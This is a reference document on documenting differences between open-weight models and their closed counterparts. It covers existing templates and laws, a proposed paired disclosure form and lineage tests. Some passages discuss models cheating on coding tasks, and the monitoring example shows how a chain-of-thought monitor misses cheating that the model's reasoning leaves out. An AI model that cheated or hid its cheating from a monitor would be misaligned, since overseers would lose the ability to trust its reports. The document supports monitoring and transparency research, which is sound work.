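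Comparing the models' answers is cheap while Meta still serves the closed version of 1.2. The prices DataNorth gives work out to $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens on the standard tier. A test with 2,030 prompts, enough for a 2-point margin when both models score about 95%, would cost about $27 if each prompt took 500 tokens and each answer 3,000. Meta's "contributor" tier would reduce this to about $1.30, but Meta may train future models on whatever people send there, which could spoil the test for the next version.

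Several companies host Muse Spark Open, so testing it doesn't require special hardware. But testers need to check the numerical format. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would need about 1.6 terabytes. The two Mac Studios that Meta recommends have about one terabyte of memory in total, so anyone running the model on them must be using fewer bits. If compression changes some answers, those changes will look like differences between the open and closed models.

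Even a careful comparison of refusal rates won't isolate the effect of the extra safety training, because filters also affect the closed service's rate. Suppose the open model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the closed service refuses 92%. The safety training might have added 20 points to the open model's rate while filters added 22 to the closed service's, or both might have added almost nothing. Meta could separate the two effects by running the closed version without its filters.

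Outsiders can also test indirectly whether findings about an open model's internals apply to the closed model. A researcher could find a refusal direction in Muse Spark Open, use it to rank 500 borderline requests by how likely they are to be refused, and then send them to the closed model. If the closed model mostly refuses the requests ranked most likely to be refused, the direction helps predict its refusals. The researcher should then repeat the test with a direction from an unrelated model, such as Gemma 4. If Gemma's ranking predicts the refusals equally well, the two Muse models' shared base adds nothing to the prediction, and the requests are probably easy to rank.

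Subliminal learning could provide another test, if Meta's terms allow it. Researchers would tell the closed model to love owls and have it generate lists of numbers, which anyone can do through the API. They would then fine-tune both Muse Spark Open and an unrelated model on the lists. If only Muse Spark Open then showed a preference for owls, that would be independent evidence that it shares starting weights with the closed model. Researchers could try the same test with version 1.3 to check PyTorch's claim about it. A negative result would mean much less, because the effect doesn't always appear even between identical models. Fine-tuning an 816-billion-parameter model is also expensive.

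The release lets researchers who study monitoring compare the model's reasoning with what it tells the user. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open writes separate commentary that states its intentions before it acts. Researchers can give it tasks on which it sometimes cheats and count how often the commentary omits something in the chain of thought. If a closed service shows only the commentary, the results would give a rough idea of what its users might be missing.

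Muse Glimmer also becomes more useful because researchers can now look inside both the distilled student and a model that is probably close to its teacher. They could learn a map between the two models' activations and see which kinds of findings still hold after distillation.

None of this evidence pairs Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, with an open model for comparison. Muse Wonder is closed, and TechCentral.ie reports that Meta hasn't published any performance data for it.

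### How strong is the evidence for each difference?

The ratings in the table concern whether a difference can change results, and say nothing about how much it matters for a particular pair.

| Difference between the models | Type of finding affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Hidden traits passing through unrelated data | Fairly strong: experiments on several models and a proof for small steps, but the role of LoRA is in dispute |
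| Starting weights | Exact location of components | Moderate: clear in Trott's experiments, but only for very small models |
| Base model and earlier post-training | Rate of emergent misalignment | Moderate: rates differ widely, but nobody has isolated the cause |
| Data used for narrow fine-tuning | Rate of emergent misalignment | Strong: large changes in open models |
| Fine-tuning method | Subliminal learning; possibly emergent misalignment | Limited: OpenAI's service doesn't disclose its method |
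| Post-training on the same base | Directions and SAE features | Mixed: they often carry over, with at least one clear failure |
| Size and architecture | Exact directions | Strong that they can't be copied between vectors of different lengths; moderate that learned maps can translate them |
| Safety post-training | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | Moderate: large changes between Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1, but Meta changed other things too |
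| Reasoning effort | Scores in mathematics and coding | Strong for gpt-oss; not shown for its closed relatives |
| Amount of biology data in pre-training | Biology capability | Weak: Wallace and colleagues found little effect in one imperfect comparison |

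## What existing templates and laws require

None of the main templates and laws on AI documentation requires a developer to explain how its open model differs from its closed flagship in starting weights, post-training or test conditions. Any of these can affect whether a finding transfers between models. Most of the templates and laws deal with one model at a time. A few come close by calling for details of what changed since the last version or which model the developer started from.

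### Model cards and the Model Openness Framework

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, the oldest of these templates, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), partly to help people choose between models. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections, which cover topics including the model's basic details, intended use, training data, test results, ethical issues and caveats. Under the basic details, the developer should state which version the card describes and how it differs from previous versions. The template asks only for differences between successive versions of the same model, so OpenAI could follow it fully in a card for gpt-oss without mentioning o3, because gpt-oss isn't the next version of o3.

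For everything else, Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to compare models by putting two cards side by side. That only works if both cards report the same tests under the same conditions. Meta wrote the documents for both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.1, yet each of the eight benchmarks they share has some obstacle to comparison.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades a release by which components the developer makes available, such as weights, code, data and documentation. It requires a model card to carry an open licence but only recommends what the card should contain. The framework is of little use for a closed flagship, which has hardly any released components to grade. A developer could get full marks for an open model while giving readers detailed information about only that side of the comparison.

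### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. A company earns the "model dependencies" point by disclosing which models it derived its flagship from, including any teacher used for distillation.

That would be useful to know about an open sibling, but Wan and colleagues score only one flagship per company. OpenAI chose o3, Google chose Gemini 2.5 and Meta chose Llama 4, each in consultation with the researchers, so the index has no scores for gpt-oss or Gemma. The indicator also covers only the models a flagship came from, not those derived from it. If a future edition scored Muse Spark, Meta could earn the point by naming the models Muse Spark came from, without mentioning that Muse Glimmer came from Muse Spark.

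In this latest edition, Google scored 41 out of 100, down 6 points from 2024. OpenAI scored 35, down 14, and Meta scored 31, down 29. Some of the fall is due to stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators are new and others are harder to satisfy. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that OpenAI and Google got no points in the group of four indicators that includes model dependencies. Meta, whose flagship at the time was downloadable, unsurprisingly got at least one. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose from openness.

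Several other indicators cover conditions that matter when comparing an open model with a closed one, including the numerical precision of the model customers get, the default system prompt, whether users can see the chain of thought, and whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat an evaluation. If Wan and colleagues scored the open sibling as well as the flagship, readers could work out some of the differences by comparing the two sets of disclosures.

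### STREAM and test conditions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with "gold standard" examples of good reporting. The topics covered include which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

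STREAM doesn't require developers to compare two models, but following it would fix much of what is wrong with existing comparisons. If Meta had used a checklist like this for its six science tests, readers could better judge whether the 13-point gap between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.0 on one of them came from the models or from the test settings.

The standard is narrow and voluntary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three frontier model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. A version for refusals or chain-of-thought monitoring would need different criteria, including a rule for what counts as a refusal.

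### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office can start enforcing them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the rules took effect, so enforcement starts a year earlier for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini.

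*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out the documentation rules for developers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice and includes a standard form to fill in. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists OpenAI and Google as signatories, but not Meta. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can document its models in its own way.

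The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a field called "model dependencies". If a developer made a model by modifying or fine-tuning one already on the market, the developer must give the earlier model's name and, where needed, its version. Otherwise, the developer writes "N/A". The table shows what each developer would probably write if it used the form.

| Open model | Likely entry | Reason |
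|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | N/A | Similar methods to o3's don't make it a modified o3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | OpenAI trained it further from gpt-oss |
| Gemma 4 | N/A | Shared research and a shared tokenizer don't count |
| Muse Glimmer | N/A | Meta trained new weights, with Muse Spark as teacher |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta modified it, provided that 1.2 was already on the EU market |

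The entry for Muse Glimmer is the most debatable because a regulator might count distillation as modification. Read literally, though, the form lets a developer answer "N/A" for a model that learned from its flagship for 95% of pre-training. The entry for Muse Spark Open identifies the right counterpart but doesn't describe the changes, and no other part of the form requires the developer to describe them. One form can cover several publicly available versions of a model, and the developer doesn't have to explain how they differ.

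Muse Spark's role might be disclosed in another field, where developers describe how they obtained their data and name any models they used to generate synthetic data. But only regulators can ask for that field or for the description of the training process, where a developer would be most likely to mention distillation.

Developers must also provide evidence of which model the form describes. For downloadable weights, this can be a secure hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a closed service, it can be a web address, but the developer can replace the model and keep the same address. The form therefore identifies an open model much more reliably than a closed flagship.

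The only real comparison between two models in the Code's safety chapter is the "similarly safe or safer" test discussed earlier. A developer has to make that comparison only if it wants to skip some of the testing.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts developers of some open models from having to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

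OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which should qualify it for the EU's lighter documentation requirements for open models. The EU therefore requires fuller documentation of OpenAI's closed models than of its open one. This difference is reasonable if the documentation is meant to help companies use the model, because they can find details such as the number of layers in the files they download. It is less reasonable for someone comparing the open and closed models, because the number of training tokens, the amount of computing used and the model that generated the synthetic data can't be determined from the weights.

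An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for that summary includes a category for synthetic data, which may be the best place in the EU documents to look for a public mention of a teacher model.

### California and New York

California's law applies to larger models than the EU's does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. "Deploy" includes letting others modify or copy the model, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

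The required contents are modest:

- All frontier developers give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details.
- Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their own safety framework.

None of this requires a developer to describe the model's architecture or training, let alone compare it with another model. The phrase "substantially modified" comes closest to requiring a comparison, because a developer has to compare a new version with the old one to decide whether it needs a new report. Large developers must publish how they make that decision, but they don't have to publish the comparison itself.

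Even when a statement is voluntary, the law bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. Meta's argument that Muse Glimmer is safe because it is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 depends on the rating Meta gave Muse Spark. If Muse Spark is a frontier model, the ban covers that rating, but it would usually not cover a vague claim that two models had "similar" post-training.

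A separate California law, which Senate Bill 53 mentions as background, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems that are available to Californians. It also covers "substantial modifications" to those systems. The law does not exempt an open model for being small, but each set of documentation again describes only one system.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further by also counting a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had used a frontier model, or its output, to train it to similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version might have covered Muse Glimmer if Muse Spark met the law's thresholds, although Meta could have argued that a 30-billion-parameter model isn't similarly capable.

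Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's law in March 2026 that drops the clause on distillation and copies most of California's definitions and reporting duties, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The official text still differs slightly from California's. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" matters such as risk thresholds, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, while California only requires them to describe how they "approach" them. As of 10 November 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still listed 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

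Even the original clause would only have made developers report on a larger number of distilled models. They wouldn't have had to explain how the student differed from its teacher.

### Which open models get lighter duties?

A developer's open model often faces lighter legal duties than its closed flagship, but the reason varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, it can be the open model's licence or the amount of computing used to train it. In California, it can only be the computing, because the law doesn't exempt open weights. New York exempts universities doing academic research, but Cooley doesn't mention an exemption for open models there.

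The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token shows roughly how far the open models are from the thresholds:

tokens needed = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters)

| Open model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1B | 330 trillion | 3,300 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 54 trillion | 540 trillion |
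| Muse Glimmer | 29.6B | 56 trillion | 560 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42B | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |

Muse Glimmer's training probably used around 15 trillion tokens, so it is well below both thresholds. gpt-oss is almost certainly below both too, and Gemma 4 probably is. Muse Spark Open could be on either side of the EU threshold. It would be far below the American one on pre-training alone, but reinforcement learning counts as well, and Meta hasn't disclosed how much it used.

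Muse Spark Open is also an exception to the idea that open models have lighter duties than their closed siblings. Meta made it by training Muse Spark 1.2 further, so its total training compute is at least as high as the closed model's. If the closed model is above a threshold, the open one is too, and in the EU it would lose the open-source exemption. Muse Glimmer started from new weights. California's definition counts further training of "a preceding foundation model" but doesn't mention compute used to train a teacher model.

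So the lighter duties apply mainly to small models made by distillation or a similar recipe. Outsiders most need the developer's help with these same models, because they can't assume that the open and closed models share a base.

California's legislators seem to have expected some of these gaps. In the law's findings, they write that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. New York's regulator can go further, because it can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could presumably use that power to ask developers about siblings without a new statute, at least for models the law already covers.

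### Tiers, ranges and marked redactions

The most useful precedent in these laws is that different readers can get different amounts of detail. In the EU form, the AI Office gets the most precise figures.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training data size | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
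| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days | Range of months | Nothing |
| Training process | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Model dependencies | Names and versions | Names and versions | Names and versions |

Rounding lets a developer disclose something about a closed model without revealing its exact design. The form's ranges for parameters include 15 to 50 billion and 500 billion to 1 trillion. If Meta had published only these ranges for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2, readers would have known in August that Muse Spark 1.2 was between 10 and 67 times larger. The actual ratio is about 28. Rough ranges for both models would have been more useful for comparing them than Glimmer's exact size alone.

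The form is much less helpful to researchers because it has no column for the public. Companies that build on a model should receive the information meant for them without asking. Regulators have to request theirs, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. They must then protect trade secrets. A university group studying gpt-oss to learn about o3 doesn't fall under any of the form's three columns unless it also builds an AI system.

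California also has a confidential tier. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. A confidential tier can therefore end up holding information that would otherwise have been published.

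Senate Bill 53 also has a sensible rule about redactions. Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Cooley doesn't list redactions among the differences between the two states' laws, so New York's rule is probably much the same.

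Marking redactions makes it easier to interpret what a developer leaves out, but only for information the developer is required to provide. Neither state requires developers to describe post-training, so they can omit how it differs between their open and closed models without marking the omission.

An auditor could check the full version without making it public. The original RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but the amended law dropped this requirement. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to bring in third-party verification (New York State Senate, 2026). Both the original audit requirement and the new bill concern whether a developer has followed the law, so an auditor would have no reason to check a claim that two models are "similar" unless the law required the developer to make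 that claim.

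## What a standard disclosure would contain

A developer can comply with every law and template described so far without comparing its open model with its closed flagship. The form proposed below would add that comparison. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. The idea of documenting a pair of models comes from published work on successive versions of a single model.

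### The closest published proposal

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "transition report" that describes a reference model, an updated model made from it, and the change that turned one into the other. The paper includes a report for a small Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The original model told users to get immediate help in 29.0% of urgent cases, and the fine-tuned version did so in 10.8%. The report gives a confidence interval for the drop, identifies the layer where the two models differ most, and describes an experiment showing that this layer contributes to the change. It also lists what the researchers didn't establish, such as when during training the change first appeared.

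As a control, Ciaperoni and colleagues also fine-tuned another copy of the Qwen model on correct medical advice. Its rate of urgent recommendations didn't change significantly, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop. In a second experiment, with a Llama model, they added "but it's probably something serious" to urgent cases. The original model then recommended urgent care more often, but the phrase barely affected either a version trained on bad medical advice or a control version trained on creative writing, so the weaker reaction can't be attributed specifically to the bad advice.

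Anyone comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini would need a control too, such as Gemma 4 or another unrelated model.

The transition report would suit Muse Spark Open, which Meta made by giving Muse Spark 1.2 additional safety training. It doesn't suit most open siblings, because it is designed for cases where a known change turned one model into the other. For example, OpenAI didn't make gpt-oss by updating o4-mini, and the two probably differ in many ways.

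Other proposals cover smaller parts of the problem. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compares two versions of a model by how much each input feature contributes to their predictions. A forum post, *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, calls for model cards that take little effort to write and contain claims readers can compare and disprove. The form below has the same aims.

### The form

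The developer fills in one form for each pair of models, so comparing gpt-oss-120b with both o3 and o4-mini takes two.

| Field | What the developer states | Claims it helps to assess | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counterpart | Name, dated version and product | Any claim about the closed model | Request that version from the service |
| 2. Kinship | Type of relationship; any teacher, its version and the stages it was used in | The open model inherited a behaviour | Compare the two models' answers with an unrelated model's |
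| 3. Starting weights | Whether the models share a pre-trained base, only the random initial weights, or neither | Directions and hidden traits carry over | Subliminal learning or lineage tests, with limits |
| 4. Architecture | Dense or mixture of experts, layers, vector length, size range | Exact findings about internals | Mostly impossible without an auditor |
| 5. Tokenizer | Vocabulary and special tokens | Findings about how text is split | Compare token counts |
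| 6. Pre-training data | Main sources, cutoff, large additions or removals | The closed model knows the same facts | Ask about events from successive months |
| 7. Data filters | Topics filtered, and whether the filters and thresholds match | The closed model lacks the same knowledge | Knowledge tests, where the service will answer |
| 8. Post-training | Each stage in order, with its graders and sources of examples | Refusals, tone and tool use carry over | Only indirectly, from behaviour |
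| 9. Pressure on the chain of thought | Any reward, penalty or selection based on the reasoning, including its length | Monitoring results carry over | Impossible without an auditor |
| 10. Safeguards | Filters, hidden prompts and account controls, in tests and in the product | A refusal rate describes the model and not the system | Limited comparisons between products |
| 11. Paired evaluations | Both results, with prompts, sample size, effort, tools and intervals | The size of a difference | Rerun the tests |
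| 12. Known behavioural differences | Every significant difference the developer knows of | A finding is likely to fail | Look for differences missing from the list |
| 13. Fair-proxy statement | Findings for which the open model is, or isn't, a fair stand-in | The particular claim a researcher wants to make | Test a listed finding on both models |
| 14. Change log | Dated changes to either model or its safeguards, and the fields affected | The claim still holds today | Rerun a fixed set of prompts |

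The training fields are useful even alongside paired evaluations, which measure only the combined effect of all the differences. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue similarly that evaluation shows what changed but not why, so it can't predict what the next change will do. Researchers also need to know how the models differ to study questions that no developer has tested.

An entry under paired evaluations can be short. For Lark and Heron, the invented models from earlier, it might read, "On the 500 attached prompts, at medium effort and without tools, Lark refused 405 and Heron 2.3 refused 440." Readers can calculate that the difference is 7 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3 to 11.

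OpenAI comes close to this for one coding test, SWE-bench Verified. It says all its runs used the same 477 tasks. If each model had attempted each task once, the 5.7-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini would have a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. But OpenAI describes the software that connected o3 and o4-mini to the code without saying whether gpt-oss used it too. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in that software.

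Developers may not know all the behavioural differences between their models, but they can look for them cheaply. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two automated methods of finding differences and tests them on a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found undocumented differences. For instance, the preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable one. Outsiders can run the same kind of search on an open model and a closed one to find differences the developer didn't list.

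The fair-proxy statement is the most unusual field. The developer has both models and has probably run tests on them that it never published, so its opinion is useful even without the evidence. A developer might write, "We consider Lark a fair proxy for Heron 2.3 when ranking jailbreaks by strength, but not when estimating how often they succeed." Outsiders could test this claim on a dozen jailbreaks.

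Developers need a rule for which changes to record in the change log. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) suggests fully re-evaluating the model after a large change in capabilities or refusals, updating its documents after a measurable drift in behaviour, and adding a log entry after a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends a change log for each new model version, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong.

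A log is necessary because developers also edit documents without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected the catastrophic-risk policies of twelve developers and found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Anthropic has shown that developers can do better, at least for policies, by publishing a marked-up comparison with every revision of its scaling policy from version 2.2 onwards.

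### Same, different or withheld

For fields 3 to 10, the developer first answers "same", "different" or "withheld", and can then add details. If it hasn't checked, it leaves the field blank. "Similar" isn't an option, so a developer that used nearly the same post-training for both models has to answer "different" and can then explain that only the safety examples changed.

This lets a developer disclose how two models are related without revealing the closed model's details. Suppose OpenAI answered "different" for the number of layers in gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. Readers would learn that o4-mini doesn't have 36 layers, as gpt-oss-120b does, which is of little use to a competitor. But a researcher who found something at layer 20 of gpt-oss-120b would know not to look for it at the same layer of o4-mini.

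Answering "same" can reveal more than answering "different". Anyone can count the layers in an open model, so a developer that says its closed model has the same number has disclosed that number. The closed model's details stay secret only if the answer is "different" or if the open model's value is secret too, as the exact mix of training data usually is. For example, Meta could say that Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark had the same data filters without describing the filters.

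"Withheld" can also reveal the answer. If a developer answers "different" whenever that is true and "withheld" only when the models match, readers will learn that "withheld" means "same". To avoid this, the developer should decide which fields to withhold before looking at the answers, and keep to that choice for all its models.

The format also makes it easier to tell why information is missing, because developers write "withheld" for what they keep secret and leave a blank for what they haven't checked. Readers could count both kinds of entry to see whether a developer withholds more with each release.

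### gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini

The table fills in the form for gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, using the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's launch post and the study by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI may disclose more in o4-mini's own documents, but the form is meant partly to save readers from combining several sources.

| Field | What OpenAI discloses with gpt-oss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Counterpart | Names o4-mini, without a dated version | Partly answered |
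| 2. Kinship | "A similar process" for post-training; nothing about a teacher | Partly answered |
| 3. Starting weights | Nothing | Blank |
| 4. Architecture | Implies that o4-mini is larger | Partly answered |
| 5. Tokenizer | Same for ordinary text; gpt-oss has extra tokens for its chat format | Answered |
| 6. Pre-training data | Different: OpenAI roughly halved some biology data for gpt-oss only | Answered |
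| 7. Data filters | GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss; nothing about o4-mini | Blank |
| 8. Post-training | "Similar", with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Partly answered |
| 9. Pressure on the chain of thought | No direct pressure for gpt-oss; only a general principle that may cover o4-mini | Partly answered |
| 10. Safeguards | Different: OpenAI's own services have extra protections, which it doesn't list | Answered |
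| 11. Paired evaluations | Results for both models on many tests, without intervals and mostly without sample sizes | Partly answered |
| 12. Known behavioural differences | gpt-oss is worse at protecting system messages and hallucinates more | Partly answered |
| 13. Fair-proxy statement | Nothing | Blank |
| 14. Change log | Nothing | Blank |

OpenAI answered three of the fourteen fields, partly answered seven and left four blank. A stricter reader would count only the tokenizer field as answered, because the answer about pre-training data covers only one known difference and the answer about safeguards gives no details.

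The architecture entry relies on a passing remark about hallucinations, in which OpenAI contrasts gpt-oss with "larger frontier models". The remark implies that o4-mini is larger than gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much or whether it means total or active parameters.

Developers could complete most of the partial answers with little work. OpenAI must know which version of o4-mini it tested and how many prompts it used, and it could replace "similar" with a list of the stages that differed.

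### Following one result through the form

Suppose researchers use a second model to monitor gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, and the monitor catches 360 of the 400 cases in which gpt-oss-120b cheats on a coding task. That is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 93%. The researchers want to know whether the monitor would also catch about 90% of o4-mini's cheating.

The most relevant field is pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's general principle makes it fairly likely that it treated o4-mini like gpt-oss here. If it didn't, the researchers would learn very little from the 90%.

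Even if OpenAI confirmed that the two models were the same in this respect, the catch rate could differ because of other parts of their post-training. Suppose that the monitor catches 95% of cheating when the model mentions it in its reasoning and 15% when it doesn't. If gpt-oss mentions 94% of its cheating, the overall rate is:

0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 15% ≈ 90%

If o4-mini mentions only 60% of its cheating, perhaps because it reasons more briefly, the same monitor catches:

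0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 15% = 63%

None of OpenAI's paired results would help the researchers choose between these figures. The tests cover mathematics, coding, refusals and factual knowledge, but not how often either model cheats or mentions cheating in its reasoning. The differences OpenAI reports are also a reason for caution, because o4-mini follows system-message instructions better than the open model does. Telling both models not to cheat might therefore leave o4-mini with fewer cases of cheating, and perhaps subtler ones.

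So the researchers can conclude that the monitor is worth trying on o4-mini, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed any difference that would obviously make it fail. They can't quantify how well it would work, or even give a useful lower limit.

Two additions to the form would help. If OpenAI answered "same" for pressure on the chain of thought, that would remove the most serious reason for doubt, though the exact rate would still be unknown. If it also stated that gpt-oss was a fair proxy for ranking monitors, the researchers could expect the best of five monitors on gpt-oss to be among the best on o4-mini. Measuring the rate would require running the monitor on o4-mini's full reasoning, which OpenAI could do in-house and report in one line.

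### Checking the counterpart

Outsiders can check a paired result only if they can still use the version that the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through their own services. All nine date or number their model versions, and five explain how customers can keep using a fixed one. But only Anthropic identified the fixed version it had evaluated for safety, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine let outsiders confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

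OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that connects the two names. The name "deepseek-chat" is even less informative, because DeepSeek used it for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

Developers should name the dated version on the form and keep it available for a stated period, perhaps a year after they replace it. Serving an old model ties up hardware, so a developer could limit access to researchers who apply. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September, but another host is a poor substitute because the same model can behave differently there. Microsoft, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

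A standard disclosure would also identify the open model precisely. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, but Groq doesn't disclose which format it uses. Researchers who test the model through a host should report the host and format, or run the downloaded file themselves.

Readers still have to take the developer's word for a date. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a hash, which would change if anyone altered the model, and keeps older versions available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cites research on trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. Either method could show that a model hasn't changed since the evaluation without revealing its weights, although readers would have to trust the company to report the hash accurately.

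Testers may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, including OpenAI and Google, have terms that ban benchmarking or that they could use to stop it, such as a ban on building competing products. A developer that fills in the form should also give people explicit permission to check its answers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

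### What lineage tests can show

Statistical tests can provide evidence that two models are related, but none of them can replace the developer's answers.

The easiest signal to obtain is the number of tokens a service reports for each request. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent 30 texts to pairs of models and calculated how often the two counts differed by the same amount. A hidden system prompt would explain a constant difference, because it adds the same number of tokens to every request. Chen set a threshold that correctly separated related from unrelated models in 12 pairs, then tested it on 12 new pairs.

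Only six of the new pairs gave usable results, mainly because of rate limits and services that didn't report token counts. The test recognised two of the four related pairs and rejected both unrelated ones. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is 15% to 85% for the share of related pairs it recognises and 34% to 100% for the share of unrelated pairs it rejects. Matching counts are therefore good evidence of a shared tokenizer but not of shared weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Some Gemini models returned no counts through the service Chen used, so anyone comparing Gemma's tokenizer with Gemini's may have to go to Google directly.

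Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether somebody made one model by modifying another:

1. The tester gives both models the same random prompts and records how often they produce the same next token.
2. The tester does the same with several unrelated control models.
3. The suspected parent passes only if it agrees with the tested model significantly more often than every control does.

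Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the tested model on 60% of 1,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees on 50%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 10-point gap is 4.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the same gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the suspected parent would fail the test.

In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. But none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy modification can hide a relationship and that developers who know about the test could try to evade it.

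The test can also give false positives for siblings, because models trained on similar data can agree unusually often even if neither came from the other. gpt-oss and o4-mini probably share some data, so a tester using only other companies' models as controls might wrongly conclude that one came from the other. Other OpenAI models would be better controls, but they might be related to both. The test is more suitable for Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.2, because Meta says it made one from the other.

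Someone with both sets of weights can get a much clearer answer. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights. Under certain assumptions about architecture and training, the tests give exact p-values. A more flexible version works across different architectures, and it identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model, but its developer or an auditor could.

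*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a compromise for developers that want to keep their data secret. It tests whether a second model derives from a first by using the order of the first model's training documents, and a developer could disclose that order for only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. The tests need either a lot of text from the second model or several newly trained models for comparison.

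### Confidential audits

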